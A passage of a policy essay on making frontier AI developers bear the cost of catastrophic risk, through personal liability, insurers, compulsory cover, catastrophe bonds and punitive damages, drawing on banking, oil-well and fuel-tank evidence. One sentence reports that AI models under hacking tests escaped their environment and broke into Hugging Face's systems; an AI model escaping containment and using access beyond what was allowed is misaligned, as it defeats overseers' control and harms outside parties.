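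*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks between 1867 and 1880. Some had managers whose personal liability was lower because they had married after a change in the law. These banks borrowed more relative to their capital, took longer to admit losses, and made more risky and even fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The differences were greatest where managers' liability had fallen most, as we would expect if lower liability was the cause.

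Very few bankers can have chosen their wedding dates with these laws in mind. But men who married later also tended to be younger, and the youngest bankers may have been bolder anyway. States passed their laws in different years, which helps to separate the effect of the laws from that of age. The small size of the banks is a more serious limit on the comparison with AI. Their managers knew the borrowers and approved the loans themselves, whereas thousands of people contribute to a modern AI model.

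Koudijs and colleagues used data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census to test whether personal liability made these bankers so cautious that good businesses went without loans. Steam engines were then an expensive new technology, and firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use them. It made no difference whether the presidents of the local banks had married before or after the law changed. Evidence from one technology in one region isn't conclusive, but it weakens the common claim that liability stops useful investment.

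Shareholders could also be liable for more than they had invested. Under double liability, which applied to national banks from the 1860s and to many state banks, a shareholder with $100 of shares at face value could owe another $100 if the bank failed. If the shares in the example above have a face value equal to the shareholders' $10 million, the most they can lose rises to $20 million. The bet is then worth 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 20 = −$0.65 million to them, and a faithful board should refuse it.

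Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder liability and bank failure*, tested the rule on about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. They compared banks of similar size in neighbouring states, some with ordinary limited liability and some with a stricter rule. The rate of distress was 29% higher among the limited-liability banks. (That is a relative difference. If 10 in 100 banks with stricter liability had got into trouble, about 13 in 100 of the others would have.)

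States with limited liability might have had weaker economies, so Aldunate and colleagues also looked at national banks, which followed the same rules in every state. If the local economy had caused the difference, national banks should have shown it too. The result held, and other differences in state regulation didn't explain it. But states chose their own rules, so the comparison is not quite an experiment.

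Older research is less clear. According to a passage the economist Arnold Kling quotes on his blog, Macey and Miller (1992) and Grossman (2001) found that banks with double liability borrowed more relative to their capital. The passage's explanation is that creditors could also count on shareholders' private wealth, so the ratio of borrowing to capital overstated the creditors' risk. Grossman also found that double liability reduced risk in ordinary times but not during widespread distress, which is hard to reconcile with the Depression results.

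Receivers, the officials who wound up failed banks, collected only about half of what shareholders of national banks owed, according to Macey and Miller. In the Depression, the liability rule ruined some shareholders who had no say in how their bank was run. Congress began to abolish the rule in 1933, the year it created federal deposit insurance, and most states followed.

### Depositors and bondholders

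Lenders can restrain a risky bank by charging it more interest or taking their money out, which economists call market discipline. It depends on lenders believing they could lose money. Mark Flannery and Sorin Sorescu showed this in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields* (1996), which covers bonds that US banks issued between 1983 and 1991. In the mid-1980s, soon after the government had rescued Continental Illinois and its bondholders, yields hardly reflected how risky each bank was. By the end of the decade, the government had let bondholders lose money at other banks, and riskier banks paid higher yields.

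Deposit insurance offers something closer to a causal test. Eight US states introduced it for state-chartered banks between 1908 and 1917, while national banks in the same states generally remained uninsured. Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski found in *Stealing Deposits* (2019) that insured banks drew deposits away from uninsured ones and used them to take more risk. Depositors had evidently been limiting the banks' risk-taking, and stopped once insurance protected their money.

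A higher interest rate doesn't necessarily change what managers do, though. Robert Bliss and Flannery looked for such changes in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (2002). Investors noticed when a bank's condition worsened, and the prices of its shares and bonds moved. But Bliss and Flannery found no consistent sign that managers then acted as investors would have wanted. Lenders to an AI developer could likewise notice a growing danger and charge a higher interest rate without the developer delaying its release.

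Silicon Valley Bank's depositors reacted to its losses too late to make it safer. Unusually many of them had a reason to watch the bank, because about 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose during 2022, and its published accounts showed the losses. Most depositors stayed for months. They then caused the bank to fail by withdrawing $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and trying to withdraw about $100 billion more the next morning.

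The bank's internal checks also failed. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. When its models showed too much exposure to rising rates, managers changed the models' assumptions. Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and took no account of risk. The Federal Reserve also blamed its own supervisors, who found many problems but did not force the bank to fix them quickly.

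Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic in May. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* describes the government's response as an emergency intervention to stop the trouble spreading. The authorities covered every depositor at the first two banks, including those above the insured limit. Shareholders lost their investment. In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had covered much of the cost, sued 17 former executives and directors of Silicon Valley Bank for negligence. These failures are too few to establish cause and effect, but they show that a bank can have a board risk committee, lenders with a lot to lose and full-time supervisors, and still fail over a risk disclosed in its public accounts.

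### Differences between banks and AI developers

Bank losses are frequent and easy to measure. A risk officer can use decades of default data, and an economist can check the officer's work against the share price every day. A frontier developer's head of safety has capability test results but no past catastrophes to compare them with. A low score on Ellul and Yerramilli's measure of tail risk would also mean little at an AI company, because share prices reflect losses to shareholders and would miss most of the harm to outsiders.

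Banks also operate under supervisors who can inspect their records and order changes. The banking studies measure what boards, owners and risk officers add to that supervision, so nobody knows how well they would work without it. If a bank's chief executive ignores a risk officer's warning, the officer can expect an examiner to ask about it later, but no outsider with comparable powers will ask about ignored warnings at most AI developers.

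The finding about boards loyal to shareholders probably transfers best to AI companies, because it depends on who bears the losses, not on anything specific to lending. In the invented early-release example, shareholders gain $3 billion and expect to lose $1 billion, so directors who consider only shareholders should approve the release. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation exist partly to weaken that loyalty. The banks in these studies had no such bodies, so their record is a reason to worry about ordinary boards but little evidence on whether a trust would do better.

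Lenders to AI developers have more reason than bank depositors to monitor the company holding their money, because that money is not insured. But they have less power over the company, because they generally cannot demand immediate repayment.

Personal liability has the strongest evidence behind it but would be hard to copy. Under double liability, the developer's owners would have $200 billion at stake instead of $100 billion. Their expected loss from releasing early would rise to $2 billion, still less than the $3 billion gain, so they would release early anyway. Lawmakers would also need a new way to calculate what each shareholder owed, because the face value of a modern share is usually a fraction of a cent.

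Making executives and directors liable looks more practical. A few people approve a release, and a court could take enough from each of them to matter to that person, even if the total was far less than the full cost of a disaster. But the New England bankers had to pay out of their families' property. If insurers paid instead, as they did for Boeing's directors, the people approving the release would have little more to lose than before.

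## Insurers and compulsory cover

Insurance creates moral hazard, but it also puts the insurer's money at risk, so an insurer may demand sprinklers before it insures a factory, or safety tests before it insures an AI model. At the end of 2026, the largest developers have so little cover that neither effect can be large.

### How an insurer can change conduct

An insurer's underwriters, the staff who assess risks and set prices, can turn down a company that looks careless. A refusal harms the company if its clients, its lenders or the law require it to have cover. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that cyber insurers examine a client's security at length before accepting it.

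A company that receives an offer then has to look at the price. If the premium follows the risk, a developer pays less after adding a safeguard and more after publishing a model's weights. A deductible leaves the first part of any loss with the company, so it keeps some reason to prevent accidents. The contract can also set conditions, for instance that no single employee can switch off the monitoring of a model, and the insurer can refuse a claim if the company broke them. (That threat has a cost, because a refused claim may leave victims with nobody to pay them.)

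After issuing a policy, the insurer can inspect the company, ask it to fix problems and decline to renew. It may also pay for safety research that no single customer would fund. Trout gives the example of a fireproof house, which also protects the neighbours. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from that added protection, though the owner does not. An insurer of several AI developers would similarly benefit from research on safeguards they could all use.

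However, insurers profit when fewer claims succeed, even if harm doesn't fall. Trout describes cases where cyber insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This helped protect the company in court, but it learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Laws that require companies to disclose incidents make this tactic less useful.

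### When cover reduces harm

Trout's 2025 paper compares an insured company with the same company uninsured. If the uninsured company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can't improve on that and may well make the company less careful. The insurer's efforts can outweigh this moral hazard only if the company would take too little care even without insurance.

Suppose society would want a developer to spend $100 million on safeguards for a model, and the developer would spend $60 million without insurance. Being insured reduces what it would choose to spend by $20 million, but the insurer's conditions require it to spend $30 million more. The developer therefore spends $70 million, and insurance has helped. If the conditions had added only $10 million, it would have spent $50 million, and everyone else would have been better off without the policy.

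Trout finds many such pressures in frontier AI. Developers are racing for a market that may have few winners. Each pays for its own safety research while rivals copy the results. An accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company would like the others to pay to prevent it. Developers may also be judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the damages they would owe. Young companies tend to neglect unlikely disasters, and the company most willing to race ahead probably underestimates the danger most.

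On this account, insurance can help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers can abandon a chatbot that gives bad answers, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it even without an insurer. People who lose their electricity because someone used an AI model to attack the grid may never have been the developer's customers, so they would have no business to withdraw.

It is less certain that insurers would use that room. Trout's argument draws mostly on economic theory and the record of other industries. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover, though the research predates the job. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, scholars who have studied cyber insurance, think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. Both sides agree that insurance won't work well here without government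 help.

### The market at the end of 2026

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. Semafor noted that the figure was in dispute. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover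 a severe one, according to EconoTimes (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*.

Both companies kept releasing models. A developer can launch a model without catastrophe cover, so an insurer that thinks the model is too dangerous can limit its own losses but has no authority over the release.

Most standard policies for businesses that merely use AI predate the spread of generative AI and neither mention AI losses nor exclude them, which the trade calls silent cover. Insurers are now preparing to end it, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. More than 60 insurers asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI losses, and The Information reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.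 W.R. Berkley's proposed wording removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because a complaint alleges that AI was used.

Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. But Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients hadn't checked their policies.

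A few specialists sell cover that names AI. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has offered a policy that pays if a model falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla AI covers losses from errors and invented answers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. AIUC insures only companies that pass an audit against its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter. It is using conditions of cover to improve safety, as the theory describes. These amounts suit a faulty customer-service agent, but $50 million is a small sum for a frontier developer.

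Much of the research on this market comes from organisations with an interest in it. The CSIS paper received money from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers for AI, and the paper recommends licensing them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the most detailed plan for an AI insurance industry, has 37 co-authors from AIUC, Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation. Insurers' retreat from covering AI can be verified independently, because their requests to exclude it are on file with regulators. The organisations' forecasts deserve more caution. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market will develop as it did for cyber risk.

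### Why insurers hold back

Insurers have long judged new risks against a list of criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reduces the list to six for AI. These include that the loss should be accidental, that the insurer should be able to estimate its likelihood and size, and that the worst possible loss should be limited. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI clearly failed three of Berliner's original criteria. One concerned the size of the largest possible loss. Another concerned information, because a company knows far more about how it uses AI than its insurer can find out.

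The size problem arises because claims can be correlated. A fire insurer can cover 10,000 houses in different towns because they won't all burn on the same night. If 10,000 businesses run on the same model, one defect can produce 10,000 claims at once. Claims also vary widely in size. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's false promise to a passenger, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost about two million times as much.

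*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that these problems can be solved for ordinary failures of AI agents. It says policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry shares incident data, models disasters jointly and agrees on standards. But it calls catastrophes caused by frontier models, such as biological attacks or a loss of control over an AI system, "all but uninsurable" in conventional private markets.

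### Proposals for compulsory cover

If developers won't buy enough cover, or insurers won't sell it, lawmakers could require it. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Weil (2026) proposes an insurance mandate for the harms that private capital can pay for, which he calls the "insurable layer". The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would judge the models, using their own specialists or outside evaluators. Weil prefers insurers to paid verifiers because an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay claims.

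Weil's policies would cover a whole company for a year. After a significant change, the insurer would have to reassess the risk and adjust the terms. His examples are a new frontier training run, a move from hosted access to published weights, and capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. This would give the insurer time to act before a release, which courts don't have. A developer that was hard to evaluate would pay more, so it would have a financial reason to allow inspection. If the premium forced a company to slow down, Weil would count that as a success.

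Trout proposes almost the reverse, a mandate that would make a few major developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, but would not apply to routine losses. One specialised insurer would cover all these developers, preferably a mutual, which is an insurer owned by the companies it insures. With no rivals, it would not have to underprice risks to keep customers, and it would get the whole benefit of any safety research it funded. If developers failed to set up a mutual, the government could make insurers offer the cover through a joint company, though Trout expects that premiums would then be higher and relations more hostile.

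Trout and Weil disagree about where a mandate would do the most good. If Trout is right that markets already punish ordinary failures, Weil's insurers would put most of their effort where it matters least. But insurers could not honour much of the cover Trout wants if, as Weil argues, no private insurer could pay for the worst disasters.

Layered schemes are meant to avoid that problem by adding public money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cited by CSIS, sketches one with roughly $500 million of private cover at the bottom, then an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions, and the federal government above both. Nuclear liability in the United States has a similar structure. CSIS proposes preparing such a law now but waiting for better data on losses before using it. It would also define the triggering event precisely in advance. As a warning, it cites the drug company Merck, which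 spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to its $1.4 billion loss from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack.

A public layer of insurance can compensate victims, but it gives a developer no reason to delay a release unless the developer pays for it in proportion to the risk. If the cover is free or cheap, the government is in effect promising to bail the developer out.

### Catastrophe bonds

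More money could also come from outside the insurance industry. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds to hedge funds and other investors, mostly to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly fee, or coupon. If a specified AI disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which the entity would release to pay for the damage.

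The bond's coupon would have a fixed part and a part that rose or fell with an independent index of the developer's safety practices. The bond also needs a trigger for payout. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above some threshold, would be faster, but an event that reliably marks a catastrophe is hard to specify. A third option is to pay once AI-related losses across the industry pass a set total, but this weakens each developer's incentive because a rival's accident could trigger the developer's own bond.

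AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a return of five to seven times that, or 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might later grow to $3–5 billion.

At that size the bonds would hardly influence a decision to release. If a poor safety score doubled a developer's coupon, the developer would pay an extra $10 million a year, compared with the $3 billion it would gain from releasing early in the invented example. An AI disaster would also lower the value of the bonds and technology shares at the same time, which could put investors off. The bonds might still provide a useful public estimate of the danger. If nobody bought them at a plausible price, regulators would learn that investors thought the risk was higher than developers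 had assumed.

### How much cover would change the decision

In the invented example, an early release gains the firm $3 billion but raises the probability of a $1,000 billion disaster by p = 1 percentage point. The firm can pay A = $100 billion of that loss. Suppose the law makes it buy further cover of C, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects the early release to add to its claims.

The insurer expects to pay p·C more in claims, so it raises the premium by that amount. The firm still expects to lose p·A of its own. Its total cost is therefore p(C + A), and it waits only if

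1% × (C + $100 billion) > $3 billion.

That requires C to be more than $200 billion. The table shows what smaller and larger amounts would do.

| Compulsory cover | Comparable to | Firm's expected cost of early release | Firm waits if the added risk exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | The original example | $1.0 billion | 3.0% |
| $0.3 billion | OpenAI's reported cover | $1.003 billion | 2.99% |
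| $5 billion | AI Frontiers' upper figure for bonds | $1.05 billion | 2.9% |
| $20 billion | Trout's rough estimate of what insurers could feasibly cover | $1.2 billion | 2.5% |
| $200 billion | The tipping point at a 1% risk | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| $900 billion | All the remaining harm | $10.0 billion | 0.3% |

Real insurance capacity is far below the tipping point. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited or stopped their terrorism cover. The firm in the example would need about six times that amount for a single policy.

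These figures may be too pessimistic, because insurers charge more than the expected loss for rare disasters. If the extra premium for an early release were five to seven times the expected loss, as in AI Frontiers' bonds, about $29 billion to $40 billion of cover would make the firm wait. A large industry pool might provide that much. However, the high price would reflect the insurer's ignorance as much as the model's danger, so an insurer that couldn't tell safe models from dangerous ones would delay the release of both.

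The firm's wealth also matters. A developer worth $300 billion would wait even without insurance, and a listed developer may be worth more than that on paper. But much of a company's market value depends on confidence in its future, and a disaster could destroy that value before any victim was paid.

For harm the firm can pay for itself, accurately priced cover barely changes its expected costs. A 1% chance of a $10 billion loss costs the firm $100 million in expectation, whether it pays that as a premium or bears the risk. The benefit has to come from the insurer's inspections and expertise. Weil expects these to reduce catastrophic risk too, because precautions against smaller harms often also help prevent catastrophes. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Better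 containment would have prevented that incident and might also prevent a much worse one. The overlap looks weaker for biological weapons. An insurer that worried only about everyday claims would have little reason to pay for safeguards meant to stop a model from helping a terrorist make a pathogen.

### Pricing without a loss history

Sceptics say that nobody can price a kind of disaster that has never happened. Weil replies that an insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to provide cover, and that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had loss data. Trout adds that AI is in one respect easier to study than an early reactor, because testers can cheaply attack a working model and see how it fails.

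The speed of change is a better objection, and Trout accepts it. An assessment from January may be useless by June. Cyber insurers had a similar problem and have begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. But EconoFact points out that assessing cyber risk often takes intrusive access to a company's internal systems. A frontier developer would have to give outsiders similar access to unreleased models, which insurers don't have today. CSIS quotes a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not evaluate frontier models and were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

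Trout thinks even crude pricing would help, because a premium based on a company's size and the scale of its deployment rises as the company takes on more risk. Such a premium would slow the whole industry slightly, but it would give a developer no reason to choose the safer of two designs.

An insurer that charges too little to cover ordinary losses, such as those from chatbot errors, soon learns this from experience, but it might never learn that it has underpriced the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose each early release adds a 1% risk of disaster and an optimistic insurer charges for 0.1%. Ten releases would pass without a disaster about 90% of the time if the risk were 1%, and about 99% of the time if it were 0.1%, so a clean record would hardly show which price was right. The optimistic insurer would make money and take customers from more careful ones. This is a strong argument for Trout's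 single mutual over competing companies.

Weil concedes that catastrophic risks are unlikely to affect premiums, because the insurer would go bankrupt before paying for one in full. He would make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Better data would help insurers price the other risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, CSIS, and Schwarcz and Wolff all favour an official database of AI incidents. CSIS would model its voluntary reporting on the system that gives American pilots confidentiality and some protection from penalties when they report near misses.

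### Deliberate misuse

Insurers generally won't pay for harm that a customer causes on purpose, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* includes intentional acts among its six criteria. This might seem to rule out cover for the disasters people fear most, in which somebody uses a model to attack others.

A deliberate attack can still be insurable, because the attacker is not the policyholder. The developer doesn't want the attack, just as a homeowner doesn't want a burglary, and insurers do sell terrorism cover. Estimating the risk is harder, since attackers adapt to whatever safeguards the insurer has approved.

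If a developer knew its safeguards were weak and released the model anyway, an insurer could call that reckless and refuse to pay. This would punish the developer but might leave victims with nothing. Lawmakers could require the insurer to pay victims first and then recover as much of the money as the developer could afford.

Insurance may also fail to cover harm done by AI systems that act on their own. After the Hugging Face break-in, a review with input from roughly 700 security chiefs advised them to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the insurer may not have to pay for damage an AI agent causes. A mandate would have to set such definitions in advance, or companies could comply by buying policies that exclude the main danger.

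### Captives and mutuals

A developer might satisfy a mandate by insuring itself through a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them.

A pure captive, which insures only its parent, would defeat the purpose of a mandate. If the firm in the example moved $20 billion into one, it would have $80 billion left outside, and victims could still collect only $100 billion in total. The firm's expected loss from an early release would still be $1 billion. The captive's managers would also work for the company whose releases they were supposed to question. Trout would therefore bar firms from using pure captives to meet the requirement. A captive that passes part of the risk to outside reinsurers brings in new money, but only that part should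 count toward it.

A mutual is more independent, because no single developer controls its board, and its members pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to object if another is reckless. However, a mutual of five developers would spread risk over very few companies, and all five might want lenient rules so that they could release quickly. They would also have to show sensitive information to an insurer that their rivals partly own. Antitrust law is a limited obstacle in the US, where insurers are exempt from much of it, according to Trout, provided they don't organise a boycott. A mutual therefore couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a competitor.

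### Insurance in place of regulation

Trout gives some grounds for the worry that private checks will displace regulation, writing in the 2026 essay that the challenge of regulating frontier AI "can be largely outsourced to the market". CSIS acknowledges that it is uncomfortable to let private companies set public safety standards when they don't answer to voters or anyone else outside their own business. It defends the approach on the grounds that legislation is often impossible to pass, or obsolete by the time it passes.

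A well-designed mandate can limit the damage. Under Weil's proposal, insured developers could still be sued, and regulators would remain responsible for extreme risks. Insurers might even ask for stricter rules, because these could reduce their claims. But they would also have a reason to oppose a law that increased what developers owe to victims.

Insurance can also speed up AI adoption. CSIS wants more cover largely because it would help American businesses adopt AI faster, and in March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines to expand technology insurance, also to speed up adoption. If safer practices cut the risk of each use by a third but cheap cover doubled the number of uses, total risk would still rise by a third.

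### Damages for near misses

No developer or insurer could pay for the worst disasters, so Weil would also have courts award large punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a developer's carelessness caused limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. These damages would reflect the risk the developer had taken.

Suppose the early release in the example has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, as well as its 1% chance of disaster. The firm already expects to lose $1 billion from the disaster, and it will wait only if its expected loss rises by another $2 billion. Damages of $20 billion for each near miss would add that much. To make the firm bear the full $10 billion that society expects to lose, the damages would have to be $90 billion, which the firm could just afford. A penalty for a near miss can raise the firm's expected loss in this way because the firm is still solvent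 when the court imposes it, whereas the disaster itself would leave the firm unable to pay a larger penalty.

The punitive damages would be hard to calculate, because a court would have to estimate how close an event had come to catastrophe, and the two sides' experts could differ by a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. A near miss that did $50 million of harm would therefore rarely support even $500 million in punitive damages, far short of $20 billion. Legislators might avoid this limit by setting a fine in statute instead of relying on jury awards. Heavy penalties would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal works only if insurers, regulators or employees can discover them.

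## What insurers have done in other industries

Compulsory insurance for frontier developers is still only a proposal, but governments have long required other dangerous businesses to carry insurance. The rules for oil wells in Texas and underground fuel tanks in Michigan changed abruptly enough for economists to compare accidents before and after. The evidence from other industries comes mostly from histories and interviews, which are more useful for understanding what insurers do than for proving that it works.

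### Bonds for Texas oil wells

When an oil well stops producing, its owner should plug it so that brine and methane can't escape. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, and earns the owner nothing. A small Texas driller could run its wells until they were worthless, go bankrupt and leave the plugging to the state.

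In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to have a bond, a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the state if the driller doesn't clean up. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based their prices on a driller's finances and safety record. A bond creates less moral hazard than ordinary insurance because the insurer can demand its money back from the driller.

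Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects. Drillers had to comply when they renewed their yearly licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare the output of drillers already under the rule with that of similar drillers still waiting. For accidents and pollution he compared the years before and after. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* gives these results:

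| Outcome | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Share of drillers leaving the industry during the year of the change | Up 5 to 7 percentage points |
| Abandoned wells per lease, among drillers that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | Down 25% |
| Blowouts per active rig | Down 69%, or 51% relative to Louisiana |

The blowout figure is the least certain, because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could count them only statewide, not by company. The comparison with Louisiana, which had no such change, makes a national cause less likely.

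Much of the improvement came because the companies with the worst environmental records tended to quit, and larger ones with better records took over much of their production. About 28% of the smallest fifth of drillers left that year, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Large drillers, which could already pay for their own damage, hardly changed their behaviour.

The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas still has nearly 8,900 inactive wells with no owner to plug them. One reason is probably that the bonds were too small, since a company with 100 wells could post a single bond of $250,000, or $2,500 a well. Owners can also pass on the obligation to plug a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that companies often sell low-revenue wells to firms with less revenue of their own, and that wells that change hands are less likely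 to be plugged. An AI developer under an insurance mandate might similarly move a risky model into a thinly funded subsidiary, unless the law held the parent company responsible too.

### Private cover for underground fuel tanks

Fuel leaking from a gas station's tank can contaminate a town's drinking water, and the clean-up can cost more than the station is worth. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required tank owners to show that they can pay for a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to cover owners, financed mainly by fuel taxes. An owner typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or condition.

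By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995 and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One insurer's 2004 rates ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. A past leak raised the rate by 10–20%.

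*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. In Michigan, the yearly number of leaks per 100 sites fell from 6.51 before the change to 2.56 after. In Illinois, it fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Michigan's larger fall amounted to about 400 fewer leaks a year and saved roughly $400 million in clean-up costs over eight years.

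Station closures don't explain the difference, because about the same share of stations closed in both states. Among stations that stayed open, leaks fell by 4.57 per 100 in Michigan and 2.55 per 100 in Illinois. Station owners in Michigan also removed more of their old tanks, as one would expect if the premiums influenced them.

Private insurance may have prevented fewer leaks than Michigan's improvement suggests. Michigan started with more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Insurance also gave owners a reason to hide leaks, since a claim would raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues think owners were unlikely to hide leaks, because the fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day and inspectors would probably find the leak eventually, but they can't rule it out. Michigan also changed its liability and clean-up rules in 1995 and 1996, according to the Michigan Underground Storage Tank System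 Cleanup Advisory Board's *The Report* (2013), and those changes may explain some of the improvement.

Even if it does, the comparison is between two kinds of insurance. Owners with risk-based premiums had fewer leaks than owners with flat-rate public cover, but this doesn't show whether they were more careful than they would have been with no insurance. For AI, the result is therefore a better argument against cheap government cover than for private insurance in general.

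Michigan's advisory board concluded in 2013 that private insurance was "not the best method" of providing reliable protection from leaks, and recommended another public fund. Six of the board's nine members came from the fuel business, which stood to gain from public cover. The state created a new fund at the end of 2014, according to the Michigan Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy's *Michigan Underground Storage Tank Authority information and website launched!* (2015).

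The tanks are still an encouraging precedent in one respect. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* classed them with earthquakes as risks whose likelihood and cost were both uncertain, yet a private market developed. The large number of tanks helped insurers. The three states' records covered about 236,000, most of which failed in a familiar way, by rusting.

An insurance mandate can also be easier to enforce than a safety rule. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that a regulator only needs to confirm that a gas station has insurance, instead of checking that it maintains its tanks. This works if the insurer checks the tanks, or at least sets premiums that reflect their risk.

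### Boilers, electrical goods and cars

Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured boilers and sent its own engineers to inspect them regularly, often spending more on inspections than on claims. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades. But engineers also agreed on a common design code, many states made it law, and manufacturing improved, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to insurers.

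Fire insurers helped set up what became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894, when electric wiring was new and caused many fires. The laboratory tested products and labelled those that passed. Insurers and city inspectors came to expect the label, so even a manufacturer that bought no insurance from these companies had a reason to meet the standard.

American car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959. The institute crashes cars and publishes the results. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only a front corner of the car hits a barrier, and just three of the first eleven luxury models performed acceptably. Manufacturers then redesigned their cars. The institute has also estimated that drivers of cars with its best rating for side crashes were 70% less likely to die in such a crash than drivers of cars with its worst rating. Part of that gap may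 come from differences in who buys which car.

Insurers shared the cost of the laboratory and the institute, so none of them had to pay alone for research that its competitors could use for free. They also had good tests, because a car hitting a barrier in a laboratory behaves much like a car hitting one on a road. An AI model is also cheap to test, but a controlled test that asks it for help with a pathogen is less like what a determined terrorist might do over several months.

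### Insurers of police departments

Most US police departments have liability insurance, which pays when someone successfully sues over an officer's conduct. John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, studied these insurers for a 2017 article based on more than thirty interviews, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Law Enforcement and Liability Insurance* (2026).

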